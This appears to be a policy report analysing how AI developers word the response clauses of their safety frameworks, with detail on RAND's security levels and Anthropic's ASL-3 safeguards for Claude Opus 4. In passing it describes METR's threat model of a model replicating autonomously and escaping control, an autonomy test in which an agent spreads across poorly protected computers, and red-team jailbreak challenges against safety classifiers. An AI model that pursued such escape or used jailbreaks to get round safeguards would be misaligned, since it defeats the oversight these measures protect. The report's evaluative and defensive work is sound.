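# What AI developers must do when a model crosses a capability threshold: safeguards fixed in advance versus "appropriate mitigations"

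## What is a capability threshold, and what is meant to happen when a model crosses one?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Most of these developers worry about the same few risks: a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, one that makes serious cyberattacks easier, and one that can act with great autonomy, for instance by doing AI research on its own.

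The frameworks consist largely of what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to respond if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. The "if" half is a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability. A common threshold is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The "then" half is the response clause, in which the developer commits to act. It may commit to a safeguard, which is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, or to halting release or training.

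Developers commonly promise to test what a model can do before they add safeguards, and to judge how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Some make this judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

### One model, from test to response

Anthropic published an account of each step for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The threshold at issue was CBRN-3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold once it can significantly help people who have only "basic STEM backgrounds" acquire, make or use CBRN weapons. A basic background here means something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

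*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a controlled trial that Anthropic ran to find out how close its models were to the threshold. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The other also had Claude, with its safeguards removed so that the trial would measure everything the model could contribute. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would make a plan fail. Some of the outside specialists who tested Opus 4 also told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

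Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had described beforehand, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not concluded that the model had crossed it, but its policy required stronger protection for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. One part of ASL-3 restricts use, with separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude answers and block a narrow class of information about weapons. The other part protects the model from theft with more than 100 security controls. Anthropic called the step precautionary and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

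The evidence behind that decision was only suggestive. As Anthropic acknowledged, a written plan is not enough to make a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, persistence and laboratory skill. Anthropic's small laboratory study in 2024, with eight people and basic protocols, found no sign that Claude helped, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. A planning experiment in 2023 with a similar design had found no statistically significant benefit from the language models of the time. Thresholds describe how much a model would help someone in the real world, but developers can test only proxies for that. Like Anthropic, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In practice, a developer often has to respond because it has failed to show that its model is below the threshold, and proof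 that the model is above it may come much later or never.

Capability is a proxy for risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected harm from one route of attack as the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. The risk that AI adds is the difference between that product with AI and without it, summed over all routes. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply this formula to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but AI developers typically define a threshold by describing an ability instead.

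### Theft, misuse and the model itself

A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine what it does. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research nonprofit RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost only an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. With computing power and the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, a thief can run a stolen model and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer's filters and monitoring do not cover the stolen copy and no one can recall it, so the only protection is security that prevents the theft.

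Securing the weights, however, does not stop a paying customer from asking the model for help with a weapon, because that customer doesn't need the weights. Developers can limit this misuse by training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, blocking certain answers or restricting who may use the model. Some users try to bypass these safeguards with specially designed prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures mainly target what the company calls universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because building a weapon takes long and repeated assistance and a single leaked fact adds little.

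A third danger is that a model could cause harm on its own, without being stolen or misused. The standard early example comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The paper describes a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that it could acquire money or computing power, copy itself to new machines and work around obstacles. Shutting down such a model might be impractical once it had escaped, especially if even a few people helped it. Withholding it from the public is not enough, because the harm could begin during internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model. METR proposed confining the model to extremely secure settings, pausing further development, or both. For more extreme abilities, such as being able to cause human extinction,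 it suggested that a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause, since adequate protection could depend on scientific advances whose timing can't be predicted.

Stopping is also the fallback when other measures fail. In METR's example of a model that could help with bioweapons, a developer that cannot prevent users from getting that help must not deploy the model, even to its own employees. If it cannot secure the weights, it must protect them as well as it can and build no more models with the same ability until its security improves. Such a pause does not protect weights that already exist, so METR wanted strong security in place before a developer trained the dangerous model.

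### RAND's security levels

"Strong security" is a vague phrase, and RAND's 2024 study gave developers a scale for it. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, from tricking employees out of their passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then estimated, with the experts' help, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. A security level (SL) is the protection needed to withstand one of those classes:

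- SL1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted attacks on everyone at once.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target and put only moderate effort into any one attack.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders.
- SL4 should stop most of the routine operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
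- SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

For each level, RAND also listed measures that a system would probably need, including the measures for all lower levels. The SL3 list includes two independent layers of security, the SL4 list four and the SL5 list eight. SL5 also involves keeping the weights on a network that is cut off from the outside world except when the model is serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

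The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major power. A promise to reach SL4 therefore specifies the attacker to be stopped more clearly than the measures needed to stop it. RAND still uses the scale, although *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renamed its steps "weight security levels" to distinguish them from a new set of levels for protecting research secrets. RAND's SL3 is also different from Anthropic's ASL-3. Both address capable attackers outside government, but ASL-3 is one company's set of safeguards and covers misuse as well as theft.

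### From responsible scaling to Seoul

METR published its account on 26 September 2023, after consulting several parties about what it called responsible scaling policies. It asked a developer to settle five matters: which observations would show that further scaling was unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would test for warning signs, how it would respond, and how outsiders could hold it accountable. On the response, METR asked whether the developer was prepared to pause if a model passed the limits and the developer could not improve its protections quickly.

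METR hoped that such policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared and the tests caught them. It also described the policies as a first step that could not replace regulation. METR allowed that, in some scenarios, a developer might continue if it believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities plainly that its own work was no longer safe. This exception preceded and resembles the marginal-risk clauses discussed in later sections, which let a developer relax its safeguards when others already impose a similar risk.

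Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) took effect a week before METR's post. It covered only catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Both companies tied safety requirements to levels of ability or risk, but RAND observed in 2024 that developers had not yet defined concrete plans for the security their policies called for.

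Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. More had signed by February 2025 (UK Government, 2024). Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" (AGORA, 2024). A signatory may continue to develop and deploy a model that reaches a threshold only if it judges that mitigations would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no mitigation can do so, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

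That is a commitment to halt, and a strong one as written. Its force depends on who decides that mitigation has failed, and the text leaves that decision to the developer. Outsiders can check little of the developer's reasoning. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but two years later Anterola and colleagues found that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify a crossing.

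The commitments also leave the choice of safeguards to the signatories, which must explain how they will identify and implement mitigations but need not name them. A company can therefore comply with the Seoul text by listing detailed measures for each threshold or by promising to find adequate ones when the time comes, and developers have done both. In the versions of their frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta was to stop development of a model at its highest level of risk, while Amazon was to withhold a dangerous model from the public unless it had "appropriate risk mitigation measures". Amazon's wording leaves it to decide later which measures are appropriate, so a reader cannot tell what it would do. For every framework, the question is whether the developer has already said what it must do when a model reaches the threshold.

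## What does it take for a response to be specified in advance?

A developer has specified its response in advance if someone who reads the response clause today can predict what the developer will have to do when a model crosses the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, applies a similar test in grading twelve developers' frameworks. It looks for responses that outsiders could predict, "leaving as little to discretion as possible".

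Few clauses pass or fail that test as a whole, because a clause can be exact about some things and vague about others. A reader has to check six things separately: the trigger, the measure, how well the measure must work, when it must be in place, what the developer may not do until then, and who may waive any of this.

### Six things to look for

The trigger is the finding that obliges the developer to act. A cautious developer acts before it is sure that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. METR (2025) found that the developers it compared promise stronger protection when a model approaches a threshold. METR's own template policy sets the warning level even lower. Under it, a developer should treat a model as safe only if, among other things, the model scores well below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on inexpensive tests. Developers also need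 to be able to tell when a model has reached the trigger. Most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker) without specifying how much help is meaningful.

The measure is the safeguard that the developer must add. Security for the model's weights needs to be read separately from safeguards against misuse, because developers tend to be more exact about security. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established protocols from the rest of the computer industry, while no equally mature protocols exist for stopping customers from misusing a model.

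Naming a measure doesn't settle how well it must work, since a developer could keep a promise to install filters with filters that catch almost nothing. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to decide "how much" protection they need before deciding "how" to provide it. They pair each level of danger with a level of protection and tie both to the amount of risk that society will accept. Once a developer has set any two of these three quantities, the third follows. In their fictional example, if a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must keep its security at SL3 to hold the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The arithmetic depends on knowing how a test score translates into real attacks, which Campos and colleagues concede is still hard to establish.

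A deadline can fall before training, before the developer's own staff use the model, before release, or some fixed time after the developer detects the dangerous ability. Only a deadline before training protects the weights from the moment they exist. A promise to "develop" safeguards has no deadline. Stelling and colleagues found such promises common and acknowledged that they may be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards will work. Even then, a developer can commit to a timetable. For models that might cause harm on their own, against which no proven safeguard exists, Stelling and colleagues ask developers to list technical milestones and estimate when they must reach each one, given how fast models are improving.

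The clause may also bar the developer, in the meantime, from releasing the model, using it internally, training it further or training a more capable one. Stelling and colleagues look for a commitment to pause whenever the developer cannot show that its safeguards reach the required level, a procedure for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable, and a procedure for withdrawing a model that is already on sale. Developers need the withdrawal procedure because new tools and better prompting can make a model more capable after release, without any further training.

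Finally, a policy may allow its specified response to be waived. A waiver can be explicit, as when a clause gives that power to the chief executive or the board, or it can depend on what rivals do, as in a marginal-risk clause. Often the word "may" is enough, because a developer that "may" pause has not committed to pausing. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the August version of its policy, it wrote that it "may notify" them. A developer can also escape a clause by rewriting the policy. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a published log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer has learned something or weakened its promise.

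### Five grades of specificity

Developers can word the measure with very different degrees of precision. The following scale runs from the most specific to the least.

1. Named controls. The developer lists what it will do. Amazon, for instance, names the encryption standards it uses in its security. An outsider can ask whether each item on the list exists.
2. A named outside standard. The developer promises to reach a level that someone else has defined, such as RAND's SL3. It chooses its own controls but cannot redefine the level.
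3. An outcome standard with a test. The developer states a result and how it will measure it, for instance that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Stelling and colleagues use that figure as an illustration. None of the twelve developers had set a measurable target of this kind for its safeguards against misuse.
4. An outcome standard without a test. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, requires for some models that theft of the weights be "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups. That is a demanding result, but the sentence includes no figure or test by which to judge it.
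5. Review, or "appropriate" measures. The developer promises to consider the risk and do whatever it then thinks right.

Amazon's framework is very specific about some measures and vague about others. It devotes nearly three pages to security controls, but it bars the public release of a dangerous model only until "appropriate" mitigations are in place. Each measure needs its own grade, because a single grade for the whole framework would hide that difference.

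The scale measures how much a developer has decided in advance, not how safe its models will be. A company could list fifty controls that would not stop a competent thief, while a company committed only to achieving a tested result would have to keep adding controls until it passed the test, and might end up better protected. The most informative clauses combine a named control or outside standard with a test of whether it works.

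### When the parts come apart

A developer can commit firmly to a halt without defining the safeguards that would end it. OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and the more dangerous Critical. According to Stelling and colleagues, it promised to "halt further development" at Critical but described the required security in detail only for High, so readers could not tell what security would allow work to resume. A developer in that position can resume whenever it judges its new safeguards good enough, and outsiders have no standard by which to object.

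The 2026 calls for an industry-wide pause also left key terms undefined. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, provided that several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, objects that these proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

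A developer might instead list dozens of controls and promise to add them "promptly" after a model crosses a threshold. Unless it also promises to withhold the model until the controls are working, it can go on selling the model for months without breaking that promise. It might also list controls without tying them to any threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere all named safeguards against misuse but did not specify which ones applied at which level of ability.

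### Two invented clauses

Both of the following clauses are invented, as are the companies. They address the same danger, a model that helps people make biological weapons.

Company A's clause (invented):

> If we cannot rule out that a model would significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, we will not release it outside the company until (a) an independent auditor has confirmed that the security of its weights meets RAND's SL3, and (b) our filters block at least 99% of harmful requests in a test written by outside biologists. On the day of release we will publish the auditor's name, the auditor's conclusion, and the test result. Only our board may grant an exception, and it must publish the exception and its reasons within 30 days.

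Company B's clause (invented):

> If a model could meaningfully help someone create a biological weapon, our safety committee will review the risk and we will put appropriate mitigations in place before any broad release. Senior leadership will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly settled. A names the person who receives the help and treats uncertainty as a crossing, but gives no figure for "significantly". | Open. B describes neither the person nor the amount of help. |
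| Measure | Settled. SL3 is an outside standard (grade 2) and the filters are a named control (grade 1). | Open. "Appropriate mitigations" is grade 5. |
| How well it must work | Settled. An auditor confirms the security, and the filters must block 99% of test requests. | Open. |
| When it must be in place | Settled. Before any release outside the company. | Partly settled. Before "broad" release, a term B can define as it likes. |
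| What A or B may not do until then | Partly settled. A may not release the model, but its staff may use it and A may train a stronger one. | Barely settled. B may not release the model broadly, but everything else may continue. |
| Who may waive it | Settled. Only the board, with published reasons. | Partly settled. Leadership decides, and need not explain or announce its decision. |

Suppose both companies announce on 1 March that a new model has met their trigger, and by 1 September each is selling its model to the public. What could an outsider check?

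The outsider can first check Company A's dates. If the model went on sale in May and the auditor reached its conclusion in June, A broke its promise, unless the board published an exception in time. The outsider can also ask the auditor to confirm what A published. The filters are harder to check because the biologists' questions are private, but researchers can try their own requests and ask for an explanation if many get through.

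Outsiders still can't hold A to account for some of its conduct. A's own tests are private, so if A wrongly concluded that some other model was harmless, that model would never come under the clause and nobody outside would know. If users discover a reliable jailbreak in August, A has still kept its word, because it promised only a test result on the day of release, not retesting or withdrawal.

The outsider has almost no way to tell whether Company B kept its promise. If B sold the model to ten thousand selected customers in May, it can argue that this was not a broad release. If its only safeguard was an instruction telling the model to refuse dangerous questions, it can call that appropriate. If a newspaper publishes a jailbreak, B's leadership can reply that it had accepted the remaining risk. B would clearly break its promise only by skipping the review or by releasing the model broadly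 with no mitigations, and the outsider might not learn whether the review took place.

Company A's model is not necessarily safer, because B may have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may likewise underrate a developer that does more than it publishes and overrate one that publishes promises and ignores them, and that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

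A's figures may also be too lenient. If each differently worded request had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filters, an attacker who tried 100 of them would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a patient attacker could collect many. Because A published its figure and B did not, critics can make this calculation for A before the model exists and press A to change the clause.

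### How published rubrics treat specificity

Governments and researchers have been asking for specific responses since companies began publishing frameworks. The UK government's October 2023 guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, recommended that developers set thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if those mitigations were not in place. Researchers soon began comparing company policies with this guidance.

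Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, produced the first rubric that distinguishes levels of quality. They knew of only one earlier set of criteria, the nine that Titus proposed the same year. Their own rubric has seven criteria, which graders mark from A to F using 21 indicators. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can tell if both are true.

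This rubric has no separate criterion for specificity. It belongs mainly under transparency, which covers how clearly and completely a company describes its commitments and whether it gives reasons for them. Alaga and colleagues worry that two people could read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the company had promised. Ideally, they write, a third party could implement the framework from its description alone, much as a scientist replicates an experiment. A third party could implement most of Company A's clause, although it would need the biologists' questions, but it could not implement Company B's without asking B what it considers appropriate.

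The other criteria bear on the six points too. Under robustness, a company does better if it adds safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, which concerns deadlines. Under compliance, graders look for named people responsible for carrying out the framework. A specific commitment can score poorly on feasibility, because graders ask whether the technology to meet it exists or will exist in time. For example, a developer that promised SL5 would have a clear goal but might still get a poor mark for feasibility, since RAND's view in 2024 was that nobody could yet reach that level.

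Alaga and colleagues also list weaknesses in their rubric. Many of the criteria require judgement, so graders may disagree. The seven criteria are weighted equally, although they are probably not equally important, which is one reason the paper recommends against a single overall grade. The rubric also contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade learns what to improve but not how.

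Stelling and colleagues tried to fill that last gap. They object that broad criteria such as clarity "leave open what practices would satisfy them", and they replace them with 65 narrower ones, each with a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. Several match the six points closely. For each threshold, graders check whether the developer has stated how strong its protection must be, in words and preferably in numbers. They also check whether it has defined its measures precisely, whether it has given evidence beforehand that those measures would be sufficient, and whether it will stop if they are not. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". For some criteria, a developer can get credit for outside auditing instead of firm public promises, since auditors can check what it does. No criterion is devoted to waivers, and the nearest one covers whether the company has a defined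 procedure for deciding if a model may go ahead.

The total score is a poor guide to whether a developer has specified its response. By the published weights, the criterion on halting makes up about 3% of the total, and the two on precisely defined measures, one for security and one for misuse, together make up about 5%. Most of the rest covers matters such as how a company identifies risks and who sits on its committees. A developer could therefore outscore its rivals while leaving its safeguards vague, so its individual scores on those three criteria are more informative.

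The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the safety framework section of its index, but a panel of seven experts decides how to weight them. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether companies have "concrete, measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses". The panel relies mainly on public documents and a company survey, and has to assume that official statements are true. The institute does not try to judge how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. An exact promise to reach SL3 is therefore no easier to verify than a vague one unless the developer also promises to publish an auditor's conclusion, as the invented Company A does.

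## What safeguards did Anthropic name in advance before 2026, and did it apply them?

Anthropic has specified its response in advance for longer than any other developer. It published a list of safeguards in September 2023, revised its policy three times, and had to apply the revised policy to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By then it had replaced most of the named controls with standards for what safeguards must achieve, but many of the safeguards it used came from the original list.

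### The list of 2023

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy based its safety levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 described the precautions for the models that existed then. ASL-3 was for a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to put the ASL-3 security measures in place before training such a model, and the measures against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used it.

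Anthropic's stated security goal was that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states could do so only at significant expense. The controls meant to achieve this included an inventory of all software used in development, cryptographic signatures on code, sweeps of the premises for intruders, decoy systems to expose attackers, and "multi-party controls", which stop one employee from acting alone. Staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces and could not download them. Anthropic called these items "security themes", and a few, such as the instruction to harden hardware against attack, were too vague to check.

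The measures against misuse were more specific. Before release, world-class experts had to attack the safeguards and fail to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take "at least many dozens of hours" on each topic. It would keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days and run automated misuse detection on use by both employees and customers. It would promptly fix any dangerous jailbreak it learned of, for example within "50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur".

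### From controls to outcomes

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, removed most of this detail. Its new ASL-3 requirements were almost unchanged in version 2.2 (2025), which was in force when Anthropic released Opus 4. The deployment standard required measures that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and the security standard required measures that made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

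Each standard came with criteria for showing that Anthropic had met it. The misuse standard had seven, including several layers of defence, attacks by expert testers, quick repair of jailbreaks and continuous monitoring. Most of the criteria set an outcome to achieve. For example, testers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it was not fixing the hours of testing or a pass mark, because the right pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor the model and repair jailbreaks.

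In the changelog, Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and said it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. It also reported four shortfalls from its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, though the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques to bring out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests did not establish the safety margin that version 1.0 required. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk at most, and it concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

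All four shortfalls concerned testing. They are a fair argument for loosening the rules on how and when to test, but they provide little evidence about whether a list of safeguards was too rigid, because in October 2024 Anthropic had not yet had to apply the ASL-3 list to any model.

Anthropic continued to name controls. On the day version 2.0 took effect, it published a long description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, more detailed in places than the 2023 list. The plans included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, allowing only trusted programs to run on staff computers, and setting up decoys, including fake model weights. But Anthropic labelled the description "non-binding", so, unlike with the 2023 list, departing from it would not break the company's policy.

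### What would have forced a halt

Every version of Anthropic's policy before 2026 included a commitment to halt. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Test results would trigger the safeguards. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, and also every three months. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a margin equal to about a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered a warning before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, training could resume, but only after Anthropic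 had written a better test and updated the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

The 2023 policy set a numerical trigger for autonomy. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, one of which was to write a program that spreads an AI agent across poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the response. The policy set no such number for weapons because Anthropic was still developing the tests with outside experts. In version 2.0, Anthropic downgraded the autonomy threshold to a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing, having decided that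 those abilities did not call for ASL-3 after all. The weapons threshold, which had no number, brought ASL-3 into force.

Version 2.0 also reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on tests specified in the policy. It later applied this rule to Opus 4. The new trigger was stricter in one respect, because doubt counted against release, but Anthropic now judged from its own reading of the evidence whether the case was good enough.

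Under version 2.2, the halt became a last resort. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Training could continue before safeguards against misuse were ready. Anthropic expected that withdrawal and deletion would "rarely be necessary".

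Anthropic also widened its exceptions. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its requirements substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify its own. By version 2.2 of the policy, a marginal-risk clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

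### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic knew in 2023 that it could not yet specify safeguards for models far beyond its own, so it said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the abilities that called for ASL-4 and the tests that would give warning of them. It also sketched the ASL-4 safeguards. Stealing the model should be prohibitively expensive, even for a state with help from many employees. Anthropic would need evidence that the model would not try to undermine its safety measures, and outside auditors would check the arrangements. The company warned that all of this would probably change.

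Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dropped the promise when it took effect on 31 March 2025, less than two months before Opus 4. Anthropic explained in the changelog that thresholds for different dangers do not fall naturally into matching levels, so defining a whole level at a time added "unnecessary complexity". It committed instead to reconsidering its full list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's updates page mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

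The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the change on the day of the release in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), arguing that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without meeting a condition it had set for itself. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had a defined process for changes, including board approval. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which the current policy did not include.

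Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defined the threshold CBRN-4 as the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, for example by enabling a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approach the work of a world-class state laboratory. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards but planned to describe them in "a future update". The policy was slightly more specific about AI research, where a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need, at a minimum, security capable of stopping theft by states. No version of the policy listed ASL-4 measures or even set an outcome standard for misuse, and the next version, the rewrite of February 2026, stopped defining future levels in this way.

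Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still required the company to describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it, but possibly only shortly before. The 2023 promise was meant to have them described at least one level ahead. When Anthropic announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, outsiders could compare the model with a threshold but could not tell what safeguards the company would have to build if the next model crossed it.

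### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic had prepared for ASL-3 before it had a model that might need it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need ASL-3, but it had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. That model was Opus 4, and tests did not settle whether it needed them. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under ASL-2 because that model had improved less.

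The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that check conversations in real time. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable requests. Slower, more powerful classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards. A bounty scheme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and contractors monitored public forums and black markets for others. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

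Anthropic now required an employee who wanted access to the model weights to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. It also introduced what it described as preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits, so the company would have a better chance of noticing.

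Its two reports on the activation make it possible to compare the original list with what the company did.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | What Anthropic reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | "Multi-party controls"; no direct downloads | "Strong perimeters and access controls" | A second person approves each request, and access expires |
| Staff computers | Run only allowed software | Anthropic expects to include such a control | Allowlist in place |
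| Expert attacks on the safeguards | Many dozens of hours per topic | No number of hours | Thousands of hours, mostly on earlier classifiers |
| Records of use | At least 30 days | "Any necessary retention of logs" | Monitoring, with no minimum period given |
| Repair of jailbreaks | Promptly, for example in half the time harm would take | "Promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful rise in risk | Often 1 to 10 days; weeks to months for deeper flaws |
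| Security staff | Funding for "substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees | 5.2% of employees |

Anthropic applied most of the named controls in some form. The 30-day minimum is the clearest example of a specific promise that it stopped mentioning. Its later staffing commitment was more specific than the earlier one, and the company narrowly met it.

### How Anthropic decided that it had met the standard

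In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its promise to be "robust" needed interpretation. The company wrote that it could not reliably quantify the risk and had adopted a mainly qualitative reading. It would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in their path. It acknowledged that others could read the standard as covering every path to harm or demanding complete protection, but rejected those readings because it judged that the benefit would not justify the burden.

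There was substantial evidence that the classifiers worked. In an early study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that worked across most of the questions at full detail. In a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and only four on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average. In Anthropic's subsequent tests, the version it planned to release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts using known jailbreak techniques.

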